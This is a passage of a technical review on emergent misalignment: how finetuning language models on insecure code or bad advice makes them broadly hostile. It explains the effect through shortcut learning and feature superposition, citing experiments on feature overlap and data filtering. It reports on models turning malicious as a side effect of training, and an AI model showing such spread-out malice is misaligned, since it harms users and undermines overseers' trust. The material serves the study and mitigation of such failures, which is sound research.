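Suppose a rule about the background takes 100 bits to write down and is right for 90% of images, while a rule about the bird's shape takes 1,000 bits and is right for 99%. Encoding each label takes about 0.47 bits given the background rule (−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1) and 0.08 bits given the shape rule. For 1,000 images, the rule and labels together take 569 bits with the background rule and 1,081 with the shape rule. For 10,000 images, they take 4,790 and 1,808 bits. The shape rule gives a shorter total above about 2,300 images.

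If both rules were right equally often, the background rule would still need 900 fewer bits, however many images there were. Finetuning on insecure code may be similar. If so, more examples of the same kind would not push the network from a broad change to a narrow one.

Marty and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten digits that a network had to sort into small and large numbers. The digit's colour was a simple, unreliable cue, and a watermark was a complex but highly predictive one that would fail in new settings. To estimate the length of each rule, they trained networks on data in which only one cue was informative, and added up the extra loss before the network had learned it. They then predicted how much data networks trained with several cues would need before switching from one cue to another. Across their settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated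 at 0.976.

This makes "simple" mean "learnable from few examples", so the simple cue predictably wins when data are scarce. The theory's successful prediction of where the switch occurs is more informative. More data can also do harm, because networks in the experiments abandoned the digit's shape for the watermark once they had enough data. The theory predicts a sudden switch, but real networks switched gradually. It also assumes that each candidate rule uses separate cues.

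The length of a rule also depends on what a network has already learned. If pretraining cut the shape rule to 200 bits, that rule would give the shorter total description from about 260 images instead of 2,300. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lets networks learn complex solutions from less data by shortening them in this way.

### The role of the activation function

The rule that is easiest to learn can differ between networks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on collages that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of an object, either of which predicted the label. Networks with ReLU units relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. The researchers then changed only the activation function, replacing the ReLU with functions optimised for one part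 of the collage or the other, and the networks' reliance shifted towards that part.

So the preference for the digit is not an inevitable result of gradient descent. Training favours easier cues, but the architecture affects which cues are easy. However, optimising the activation function required validation images that showed which cue to favour, and someone trying to prevent an unforeseen side effect wouldn't have these. The new function also only partly worked. Accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on them without a competing cue, and with enough further training, the networks came to rely mainly on the digit.

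### Whether larger networks avoid shortcuts

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that under one kind of training, larger networks relied more on shortcuts, even though they can represent more complex rules. The researchers gave each group of images equal total weight in the loss. The rare images where the shortcut fails, such as blond men in a dataset where most blond people are women, therefore counted as much in total as the common ones. They then measured the error on the group the network handled worst.

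For hair colour, the narrowest ResNet had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Wide ResNets, which fitted every training image, had worst-group errors above 60%. For waterbirds, a simple classifier trained on random features of the images had a worst-group error of 26.6% with 90 features and at least 42.4% with enough features to fit every training image.

Sagawa and colleagues attribute this to memorisation. A small network cannot memorise the heavily weighted exceptions, so it has to find a pattern that also works for them. A large network can use the shortcut for most images and memorise the exceptions. A short rule plus a short list of exceptions can take fewer bits to describe than a rule that covers everything. In artificial data, increasing the network's size did harm only when the exceptions were few and the shortcut was much clearer than the true cue. It helped when the groups were equally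 large. Discarding most of the common examples also worked far better for large models than giving the rare ones more weight.

Later work limits the result to that kind of training. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) trained networks with the ordinary loss, without reweighting, on four image or text tasks. Larger networks never did worse on the worst group. Larger pretrained networks did better on waterbirds and on a language task, while networks trained from scratch did not improve with size. This suggests that the benefit comes more from what larger networks learn in pretraining than from their size. These results are compatible with the earlier finding, because Sagawa and colleagues found that without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every size.

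Theory also gives little reason to expect width alone to help. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that when training starts from very small weights, the neurons that matter soon cluster around a few directions. The data determine these directions, regardless of the hidden layer's width. Hermann and colleagues found that greater depth made the bias worse.

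The evidence on whether larger language models rely more on shortcuts is mixed, and much of it concerns models from 2024 or earlier. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that larger models were more likely to exploit shortcuts in the examples in a prompt. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found the same trend with and without examples in the prompt. Both results are weak evidence about training, because prompting doesn't change a model's weights. In text classification, *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) found large language models more robust than small ones, but the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version on restaurant and business reviews that contained a stylistic shortcut.

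Finetuning a model to avoid shortcuts can make it worse on ordinary inputs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) finetuned two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on images containing misleading cues. As the training set included more of these images, the models got better at handling kinds of misleading cue they had not seen, but did worse on ordinary images. They may have learned a new shortcut.

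Size therefore doesn't reliably cure shortcuts, and the insecure-code data contain no exceptions from which a larger model could learn.

### From shortcuts to the side effects of finetuning

Shortcut learning suggests an explanation for emergent misalignment. A pretrained model already represents some broad trait, such as malice or recklessness, in a form that is easy to strengthen. Gradient descent strengthens it because doing so makes the training answers more probable, which lowers the loss. The model then shows the trait on other prompts too.

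The strongest evidence that gradient descent reduces the loss in whichever way is easiest comes from image experiments. The result holds across several architectures and has been proved in a simple case. But most of those networks started from random weights. A pretrained language model has already been trained on plenty of insecure code, so the narrow behaviour of writing it may be as easy to learn as the broad trait. The image experiments don't show which is easier for such a model. The side effects in DeepSeek-V3.1 also appeared late, which is hard to reconcile with the claim because one would expect an easier solution to appear early.

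The image experiments can't show whether a malicious character lowers the loss at all, because their designers made every cue predictive. Malice makes it more likely that code will contain some flaw, but does little to predict which flaw, or the rest of the program, so it can be at most a partly predictive cue. The argument could still hold, since Hermann and colleagues' networks over-relied on such cues when they were available enough. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that at low LoRA rank, using an existing misaligned persona is easier than learning a separate mechanism for insecure code, but this claim needs direct tests of the loss.

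The image experiments offer only indirect support for the claim that the trait is available. Hermann and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks trained on two equally predictive features usually came to represent the one that had been easier to read linearly from the untrained network. By analogy, a trait that already corresponds to a direction in a pretrained model's activations should have an advantage in finetuning. But showing that such a trait exists and that finetuning uses it requires evidence from language models, such as Nadaf's finding that removing a few directions during finetuning prevented misalignment.

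In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that there is one broad trait. They finetuned models on insecure code or on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, and scored the models' answers to 822 varied prompts. The closer a prompt was to the average training prompt in the original model's activations, the more malicious the finetuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues could also use activations recorded before finetuning to predict how aligned a finetuned model's answers would be.

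Li and colleagues also compared the directions that separate misaligned answers from aligned ones in models finetuned on different data. In the Olmo model, finetuning on medical advice and on financial advice produced similar directions (average cosine 0.77), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model increased its misalignment. Changing only the format of the training examples, such as by recasting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by about half on average.

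These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every harmful dataset switches on the same malicious persona. They count less against the weaker claim that each dataset amplifies some trait the model already has. The reported correlation with distance is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues averaged scores over groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts and reported the best layer of each model, although many layers showed the pattern.

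The shortcut explanation must also account for why the trait spreads, since becoming more malicious only on coding requests would lower the training loss just as much. Image experiments show which cue a network associates with a label, but the labels have no equivalent of a trait that can appear in any conversation. The distance results suggest that the trait is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data and weakens as prompts become less similar.

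## Superposition: more features than dimensions

In the two-weight model, the "medical" cue had its own weight. Features inside a language model share the same activations, and there may not be enough dimensions to keep them apart. A layer of width m has m activations, so it has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than that must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This interference is a plausible cause when training on one skill changes another.

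### A toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the arrangement in a network small enough to inspect completely. Its input is a list x of n numbers, each standing for one feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls at random between 0 and 1. A matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n, compresses the input to m activations, h = Wx. The same matrix then reads the features back out:

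x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W, written wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. The network's reading of that feature is wᵢ·h plus a bias bᵢ, or zero if that sum is negative. Training minimises the average over inputs of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the researchers choose the importance Iᵢ of each feature. Importance stands in for the fact that some features improve a real network's predictions more than others.

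Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features at right angles and drops the rest. Any overlap between two feature directions, positive or negative, adds to the loss, and this increase always outweighs the benefit of representing an extra feature. With the ReLU, the number of features kept depends on sparsity. Given five features and two dimensions, the network kept two features when all five were rarely zero, four when each was zero 80% of the time, and all five when each was zero 90% of the time.

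*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reason with two features in one dimension. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and is otherwise 0. If they point in opposite directions, the single activation is h = x₁ − x₂, and the network recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). This works unless both features are active, when they cancel and the network outputs zero for both. That happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². If the network instead keeps one feature and always outputs zero for the other, the expected error is p. For p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 when the features share the dimension and 0.05 when one is dropped.

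Sparsity alone isn't enough. However rare the two features are, the best linear reading of h explains only half of each one's variance.

### Five features in two dimensions

At 90% sparsity, the five directions point to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Call the features A to E, in order around it. If every direction has length 1, each overlaps its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.31 and the other two by cos 144° = −0.81. These are the readings before the bias and the ReLU, when the active features have the value 1:

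| Feature | A active | A and B active | A and C active |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only A is active, the ReLU sets the readings of C and D to zero, so the largest overlaps cause no error. False readings of 0.31 remain for B and E. A negative bias can remove these too. Lengthening every direction to 1.2 multiplies the readings by about 1.45, and a bias of −0.45 then brings B and E to zero and A back to 1. But this bias also erases any feature whose value is below 0.31. The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained had only a slight negative bias.

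Two active features can interfere in ways that no readout can correct. When A and B are active, each reads only 31% too high. But when A and C are active, B has the highest reading even though it is absent. The activations are then identical to those B alone would produce at a value of 0.62, so nothing downstream could distinguish the two inputs.

Interference between features does little harm overall because they are seldom active together. If there are five features, each active 5% of the time independently of the others, exactly one is active in about 20% of inputs and two or more in about 2%.

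### How features divide up the width

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1, and one of an opposite pair has D = 1/2. In the pentagon, D is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5. A feature that the network ignores has D = 0. The shares can never add up to more than m, as Shi and colleagues explain, and the pentagon's five shares of 2/5 use up its two dimensions exactly. Some researchers call this quantity a feature's capacity, meaning its share of the width. It says nothing about how accurately the network can read the feature.

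Elhage and colleagues tested when a feature gets its own dimension, shares one, or is left out. They trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how sparse the features were and making the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. When the features were dense, the network used the whole dimension for the more important one and did not represent the other. When they were sparse enough, it represented both, in opposite directions along the dimension. The change between these outcomes was abrupt. In larger networks, sharing began with the less important features and spread to the more important ones as sparsity increased. At intermediate sparsity, the most important features have their own dimensions, the next most important share dimensions, and the rest are not represented.

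A small change in the data can rearrange several features at once. When one of the pentagon's five features became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement dropped that feature and placed the other four in two opposite pairs.

Which features overlap also depends on which ones occur together. The toy networks tended to put features that never occur together in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference. When there was room, they used perpendicular directions for features that often occur together. When two such features had to share one dimension, the networks stored only their sum. This is the closest the toy model comes to an entangled representation, because nothing downstream can respond to one of the two features without responding to the other. It happens only when the network has too few dimensions and the features are correlated in the training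 data.

### Typical overlaps in wide layers

Random directions typically overlap much less in thousands of dimensions than in two. If we rotate the axes so that one direction of length 1 lies along the first axis, its overlap with a second, random direction of length 1 is the second direction's first coordinate. The squares of that direction's m coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the mean squared overlap is 1/m. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√m in size, and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

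When k other features are active at a value of 1, their contributions to a reading partly cancel, and the total is typically about √(k/m):

| Width (m) | Typical overlap | Typical interference from 50 active features |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.31 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 0.06 |

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) points out that the language model Llama 3 8B has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens. If each token has its own direction, some directions must overlap. Even the best arrangement of 128,000 unit vectors has a typical overlap of 0.0154, compared with 0.0156 for a random arrangement, so careful placement can hardly lower the average.

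Training can still make particular pairs overlap much more. In the chatbot example, refund requests and gift wrapping overlap by 0.5, which is 32 times the typical value at a width of 4,096. In a real model, an overlap that large would almost certainly be due to something about the two features, such as related meanings, rather than a shortage of dimensions.

### How the loss falls with width

If interference causes much of a network's error, the error should fall as the layers get wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested this with a version of the toy model in which some features occur more often than others. They controlled the degree of superposition by setting the training rule to either shrink the feature vectors or push them towards length 1.

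With weak superposition, the loss came mainly from the features that the network left out, so how quickly it fell as the width m grew depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature, and the loss fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because an active feature distorts the reading of another in proportion to their overlap, and the square of that overlap averages about 1/m. The rule failed only when a few features were much more common than the rest, and the loss then fell faster.

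Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the model's final matrix, which turns activations into token scores. The mean squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. They fitted the loss as C/m^α plus a constant and obtained α = 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore reduces the C/m^α term by about 47%, close to the 50% that the toy model predicts.

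The match suggests superposition, but other mechanisms could also produce it. Wider models in these families are also deeper, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss due to limited depth falls at a similar rate. They also cite earlier theories that predict a loss of 1/m for other reasons. The overlaps they measured are between tokens at the end of the network. A trait such as malice would presumably have its direction in the middle layers, which they did not examine.

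### Whether wider models end superposition

Wider layers reduce the typical overlap between two features, but a wider network may also learn more features. In the toy model with far more features than dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the width doubled the number of features the network learned. They left open whether large enough models would stop using superposition.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, studied the toy model further, using 10,000 equally common features of which about 50 were active at a time. Narrow networks represented some features and ignored the rest, even though all were equally useful. Wider networks represented more, and at a critical width they represented all of them. The number of features per dimension was highest near that point. Beyond it there were no more features to add, so extra width only reduced the overlaps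 between feature directions, and the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width. Some overlap remained, because 10,000 features need 10,000 dimensions to avoid it entirely.

The critical width grows roughly as k·log(n/k), where n is the number of features and k is the average number active at once. It is also higher when some features are rarer than others. This matters for language, which has a very long tail of possible features. Elhage and colleagues give the example of people with a modest public presence, themselves included. Language models contain information about such people, even though they presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. As a model grows, it can keep adding such features.

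Some evidence from language models points the other way. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The classifiers detected more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, from only a few neurons at a time. On average, larger models concentrated a feature in fewer neurons. As the models grew, some features gained a neuron of their own, but others split into finer features, and many did not change or varied without a clear pattern.

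These results concern how features line up with neurons, but two features can each be spread over many neurons without overlapping. The neurons the classifiers picked out may also matter less in larger models. In the same study, Shi and colleagues report that switching off one neuron for French text raised the loss by 8% in the smallest model but by 0.2% in the largest.

Nobody knows how many features a language model represents, so the number per dimension is also unknown. The size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary isn't a reliable count, because several entries may describe the same feature. But the interference in a single reading depends less on the total number of features than on how many are active at once. If that number stays the same as models get wider, interference falls even when the number of features per dimension does not. If wider models also have more features active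 at once, interference may fall little or not at all.

### Storing features and computing with them

A network could store features in superposition and still use separate neurons for each computation on them. Retraining one computation would then leave the neurons used by the others unchanged. If many computations share the same neurons, changing any of those neurons can affect several skills.

Elhage and colleagues showed that a small network can compute in superposition. They trained it to output the absolute value of each of 100 features. If features don't share neurons, each one needs two, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the network's 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. Each neuron handled a single feature when the features were dense, but several when they were very sparse. Some neurons in such networks cancelled the interference that others caused.

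Later experiments gave conflicting results about how readily training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network achieved a lower loss than one that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the network's design had accidentally added a weak mixture of the other features to each target, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed this mixture.

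Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the task with clean targets. When trained on squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. When trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises a few large errors more than many small ones, it handled all 100 about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. So gradient descent can find computation in superposition, depending on the task and the loss. The evidence comes from tiny networks, none trained on language.

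Computing in superposition also takes more width than storing. According to the survey, Adler and Shavit proved that a layer of width about log d can store d yes-or-no features if few are active at once. A network of fixed depth and precision needs a width of at least about √(d log d) to be able to compute any chosen list of d outputs, each true when two given inputs are both true. A layer can therefore store far more features than the network can compute from them, though the network can still compute more than one per neuron.

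A network may not use a feature it computes, even when researchers can read that feature from its activations. Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random networks make every pairwise combination of features readable without any training.

### Sharing a neuron when there is room

Neurons can respond to unrelated features even when a layer has enough dimensions for every feature, although such neurons are often taken as a sign of superposition. In a layer with two neurons, for example, two features might each have their own neuron. If both feature directions are rotated together by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so a readout along either one recovers its feature exactly.

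Features can also come to share a neuron by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. With random starting weights, one neuron may happen to respond more strongly than any other to each of two unrelated features. If training also favours few active neurons, through a penalty or noise, each feature tends to concentrate on the neuron that responded to it most strongly at the start, so the two features can end up sharing that neuron. Lecomte and colleagues established this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

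A network wide enough to represent each feature separately may still not learn to do so, because gradient descent starts from random weights and does not separate features when sharing does not raise the loss. A different random start would pair different features. Researchers can therefore recognise accidental sharing by comparing training runs, since a coupling that appears in every run needs some other explanation.

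### What overlap means for behaviour

Interference can change what a network does. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. In the toy model, Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such changes more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues trained small classifiers with more classes than dimensions and calculated, from the overlaps alone, which change to an input would be most damaging. An ordinary search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. Shi and colleagues found that when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the learned directions were at right angles and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

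These attacks slightly activate many features, chosen so that their interference adds up. Stevinson and colleagues note that most features are inactive on a natural input, which keeps the interference manageable. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that a network can be vulnerable without it.

In normal use, two behaviours can rely on features in superposition without being entangled. The overlap between two unrelated features in a wide layer is small, and a threshold can remove it completely, as it did for the chatbot's refund reply. That protection depends on the network's current weights, which finetuning changes.

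A shortage of width also does not explain why particular behaviours go together. Training on insecure code has made several different models more hostile. If training packed unrelated features together at random, the direction for insecure code would be as likely to weaken hostility as to strengthen it, and the result would vary from one pretrained model to the next. In the rubber-duck experiment, overlapping directions did not fully explain the coupling. Superposition could account for such cases only if the features overlapped for a reason, such as having related meanings or occurring together in the training data.

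## How overlapping features can turn finetuning into side effects

In *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) suggest that the features for insecure code and hostility might overlap because people in online forums often discuss careless code in heated or abusive language. A language model would therefore learn similar directions for the two, and finetuning that strengthens the insecure-code feature would also strengthen hostility.

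### From one feature to its neighbours

The derivation takes three lines. Write the activations at one layer as a weighted sum of feature directions, h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ, where each dᵢ has length 1 and fᵢ is the strength of feature i. Suppose that finetuning on insecure code moves the activations a distance α along the insecure-code direction:

Δh ≈ α d_code.

The reading of any other feature j is the inner product of its direction with the activations, so it changes by

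Δfⱼ ≈ dⱼ·Δh = α (dⱼ·d_code).

Because both directions have length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. A feature 60 degrees from insecure code gains half as much as insecure code does, a feature at right angles gains nothing, and a feature more than 90 degrees away gets weaker. Minegishi and colleagues call this gradient spillover.

In the pentagon from the toy model, the features A to E point in directions 72 degrees apart. Suppose A represents insecure code and finetuning adds 0.5 along its direction. The readings of A's neighbours, B and E, rise by 0.15, and those of C and D fall by 0.40. The model becomes more hostile if B represents hostility and less hostile if C does.

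The change can matter most on prompts that have nothing to do with A. When only C is active, at a value of 1, interference already gives B a reading of 0.31. The added 0.5 raises that to 0.46. If the behaviour that depends on B starts when B's reading reaches 0.4, it now appears, although the prompt contains neither A nor B. A's reading is still −0.31 on this prompt, so the model shows the side effect without the skill it learned. C's reading drops from 1 to 0.60.

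### What the derivation leaves out

The derivation uses dⱼ both to write a feature into the activations and to read it back out. A real network can read a feature along a different direction from the one used to write it. So can a sparse autoencoder, which reads features with its encoder and stores their directions in its decoder. In the pentagon, a network could read B along the direction perpendicular to A, which is only 18 degrees from B's own. This would keep 95% of B's strength and pick up nothing from A, but it would pick up more from C (0.59 instead of 0.31). So two features can overlap without any spillover between them if the network has learned to read each one along a direction perpendicular to the other.

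The derivation also assumes that the feature directions stay fixed while the activations change. Finetuning may rotate the directions or change how later layers use them.

The most serious simplification is that the derivation applies the update to activations, whereas finetuning changes weights. A rank-1 LoRA update adds b(a·x) to a layer's output, which changes the reading of feature j by (a·x)(dⱼ·b). Here dⱼ·b is the overlap from the derivation, and a·x depends on the prompt. If a·x is nonzero only for coding requests, a question about wishes leaves the reading of feature j unchanged, however close the two features are. Overlap can therefore explain why hostility would accompany insecure code, but it can't explain why either appears in a conversation without code. The two-weight model can explain this, because in that model gradient descent puts part of every change on inputs that all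 prompts share.

*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that finetuning on different harmful datasets changes the weights in similar directions, with high cosine similarities between the updates. This is consistent with a common set of features causing the side effects, but it doesn't show whether those features overlap with the ones used for the narrow tasks.

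### Measuring the overlap in five models

Minegishi and colleagues tested their account on three sizes of Google's Gemma-2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Meta's Llama-3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. They finetuned each model on insecure or secure code with rank-32 LoRA, for one pass through the data. They then asked the models the eight open-ended questions used to measure the headline rate for GPT-4o, and graded the answers in the same way.

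To find the features, they used sparse autoencoders that other groups had trained on these models. They showed a model a piece of code, asked it to classify the code as insecure or secure, and recorded which features were active at the last token of the request. They took the 100 features that correlated best with the label "insecure" as the insecure-code features. They chose 100 secure-code features in the same way, and 100 toxic features by comparing very toxic texts with harmless ones.

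The toxic features mostly raise the probability of swear words. The insecure-code features raise the probability of tokens such as "AccessFile" and "sendFile", and automatically generated descriptions of them mention file paths, user permissions and, in one case, scientific measurements. Neither set quite matches the concepts in the theory, since a misaligned model can want to found a cult without swearing, and code that handles files isn't necessarily insecure.

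The way of choosing features has another weakness. At the last token of the request, the model is about to give its verdict, so some of the chosen features may represent the negative judgement expressed by "insecure", or by "incorrect" in the case of bad advice. Features for negative judgements might lie closer to features for toxic language than those for positive judgements do, regardless of which features finetuning strengthens.

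For each insecure-code feature, the researchers found the toxic feature with the highest cosine, then averaged these maxima. They did the same for secure code:

| Model | Insecure code and toxic (cosine) | Secure code and toxic (cosine) | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
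| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

None of the models gave misaligned answers before finetuning. The paper does not state how many answers the researchers sampled, so the counts cannot be converted to exact percentages. One model gave 546 misaligned answers after training on bad health advice, so if every condition had the same number of answers, a count of 97 would be at most 18% of them.

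In every model, the insecure-code features were closer to the toxic features than the secure-code features were, and insecure code produced more misaligned answers. Bad advice fitted the same pattern in Gemma-2 2B, where features for incorrect health, career and legal advice had cosines of 0.25 to 0.28 with toxic features, compared with about 0.05 for correct advice. The incorrect-advice datasets also produced more misaligned answers than insecure code did (297, 419 and 347).

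Minegishi and colleagues also measured Gemma-2 2B's activations during finetuning on the eight questions, none of which involves code. The activations moved towards both the insecure-code features and the toxic ones, while their similarity to the secure-code features did not rise. Misaligned answers became more common over the same period. This shows that the shift reaches unrelated prompts, which the derivation does not address. But a common cause could have raised both sets of features without either affecting the other.

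### Where similarity fails to predict misalignment

Across model families, a higher cosine does not reliably go with more misaligned answers. Llama has the highest cosine (0.303) but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss, whose cosine is 0.168. Comparing families is somewhat unfair because their sparse autoencoders differ in size, training data and design, and a different autoencoder could give different cosines for the same model. The mismatch is still a problem for anyone who wants to use the cosine to predict how a new model will behave.

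Proximity to toxic features, as measured here, does not explain the secure-code results. Gemma-2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers after finetuning on secure code, compared with 97 after insecure code, even though the secure-code features were no closer to the toxic ones than chance would suggest. Training on any code may have weakened some of this small model's safety training. If so, proximity could explain only the 41 additional answers from insecure code.

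Within the Gemma family, both the cosine and the misalignment from insecure code fall as the models grow. Minegishi and colleagues take this as a sign that size offers some protection, but misalignment from bad advice does not follow the same trend. Bad health advice produced 297 misaligned answers in the 2B model, 546 in the 9B model and 22 in the 27B model. Bad career and legal advice also caused the most misalignment in the 9B model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study of 12 open models, the larger ones were more prone to emergent misalignment, and the correlation with size reached 0.90 for finetuning on medical data. Those models came from four families and differed in much besides size, so neither study isolates the effect of size.

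### The filtering test

If closeness to toxic features causes the side effect, removing the training examples closest to them should reduce it. Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, compared each example's activations with the directions of the toxic features, and discarded the closest half. Gemma-2 2B gave 87 misaligned answers after training on the full mixture and 57 after training on the filtered one, a reduction of 34.5%. Discarding a random half instead resulted in 84. In Gemma-2 9B, filtering reduced the count from 62 to 27, while removing a random half reduced it to 53.

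The filter clearly works better than chance, but perhaps not for the reason given. Training the 2B model on secure code alone had produced 56 misaligned answers, almost exactly the number left after filtering. We would expect this if the filter had simply removed the insecure examples. Filtering with a language model's danger rating for each example worked nearly as well, leaving 59 misaligned answers, and it didn't use any features.

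The filtered model predicted insecure code about as well as the model trained on a random half of the data (perplexities of 1.760 and 1.766, where lower is better). This favours the geometric account, because the filtered model may have lost the side effect while keeping much of the skill. But secure and insecure programs share most of their text, so a model could predict insecure code well after training only on secure examples. Counting the insecure examples that remained after filtering would settle the question.

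Filtering also changes the data without changing the angle between features. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational and that nobody has yet moved the features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment follows. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) is somewhat closer to a causal test. It identifies a small set of features that can both induce and repair misalignment, and finds that blocking them during finetuning reduces emergent misalignment. This result and the discovery of a toxic persona feature in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* are evidence that such features matter, but neither result depends on how close those features are to the features for the narrow task.

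### Crowding or association

Minegishi and colleagues averaged the best match among 100 toxic features and found a cosine of 0.209 for insecure code, about four times what chance would give. Gemma-2 2B has a width of 2,304, so two random directions typically overlap by 1/√2304, or about 0.02. The best of 100 random overlaps is about 2.5 times that, or 0.05, which is almost exactly the average they found for secure code.

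That excess is hard to explain by crowding alone, because packing unrelated features into too few dimensions would affect insecure and secure code alike. An association in the pretraining data is the obvious candidate for what brings insecure code closer to toxic language, but Minegishi and colleagues did not count how often the two occur together.

Crowding may still affect the size of the overlap. The three Gemma models have widths of 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608, which give chance levels of about 0.052, 0.042 and 0.037. The measured cosines are 4.0, 4.1 and 3.8 times those values. So the overlap between insecure code and toxic language is well above the level crowding predicts, but it shrinks with width at nearly the predicted rate. Three models are too few to establish this, and the secure-code cosines do not shrink in the same way.

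Elhage and colleagues found that features that often occur together in toy models stay perpendicular only if the network is wide enough. This suggests how both causes could operate together, with a shortage of width forcing some features to overlap and association determining which ones.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the same kind of toy model on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a short stretch of Wikipedia. The network gave similar directions to words that occur together, and the resulting interference was often helpful. If "December" appears in a passage, "Christmas" is more likely to appear, so a little interference between the two improves the network's estimate of whether each word is present. Words formed clear clusters by meaning at a width of 200 and weaker clusters at 800.

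But the clusters came back at the larger width when the researchers added weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights. The squared weights add up to about 10,000 when each of 10,000 words gets a direction of length 1, but only to about the width, 800, when the words are projected onto the main patterns of co-occurrence. Developers usually train language models with weight decay too, so associated features could stay close together even in a model with enough room to separate them, in which case making the model wider would not remove the side effect.

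To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to control both. Researchers could train small language models from scratch on two versions of a text containing an invented skill and an invented trait. Both would appear equally often in each version, but they would often share documents in one and never in the other. The researchers would train models of several widths on each version, from several random starts and with and without weight decay, then finetune every model on the skill alone and measure the trait.

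Crowding would change the trait in both versions, raising it in some runs and lowering it in others, and the changes would shrink as the models got wider. Association would raise the trait consistently, and only in the version where it had appeared with the skill. A rise that occurred only in that version but shrank as the models got wider would suggest the combination of the two that Elhage and colleagues found.

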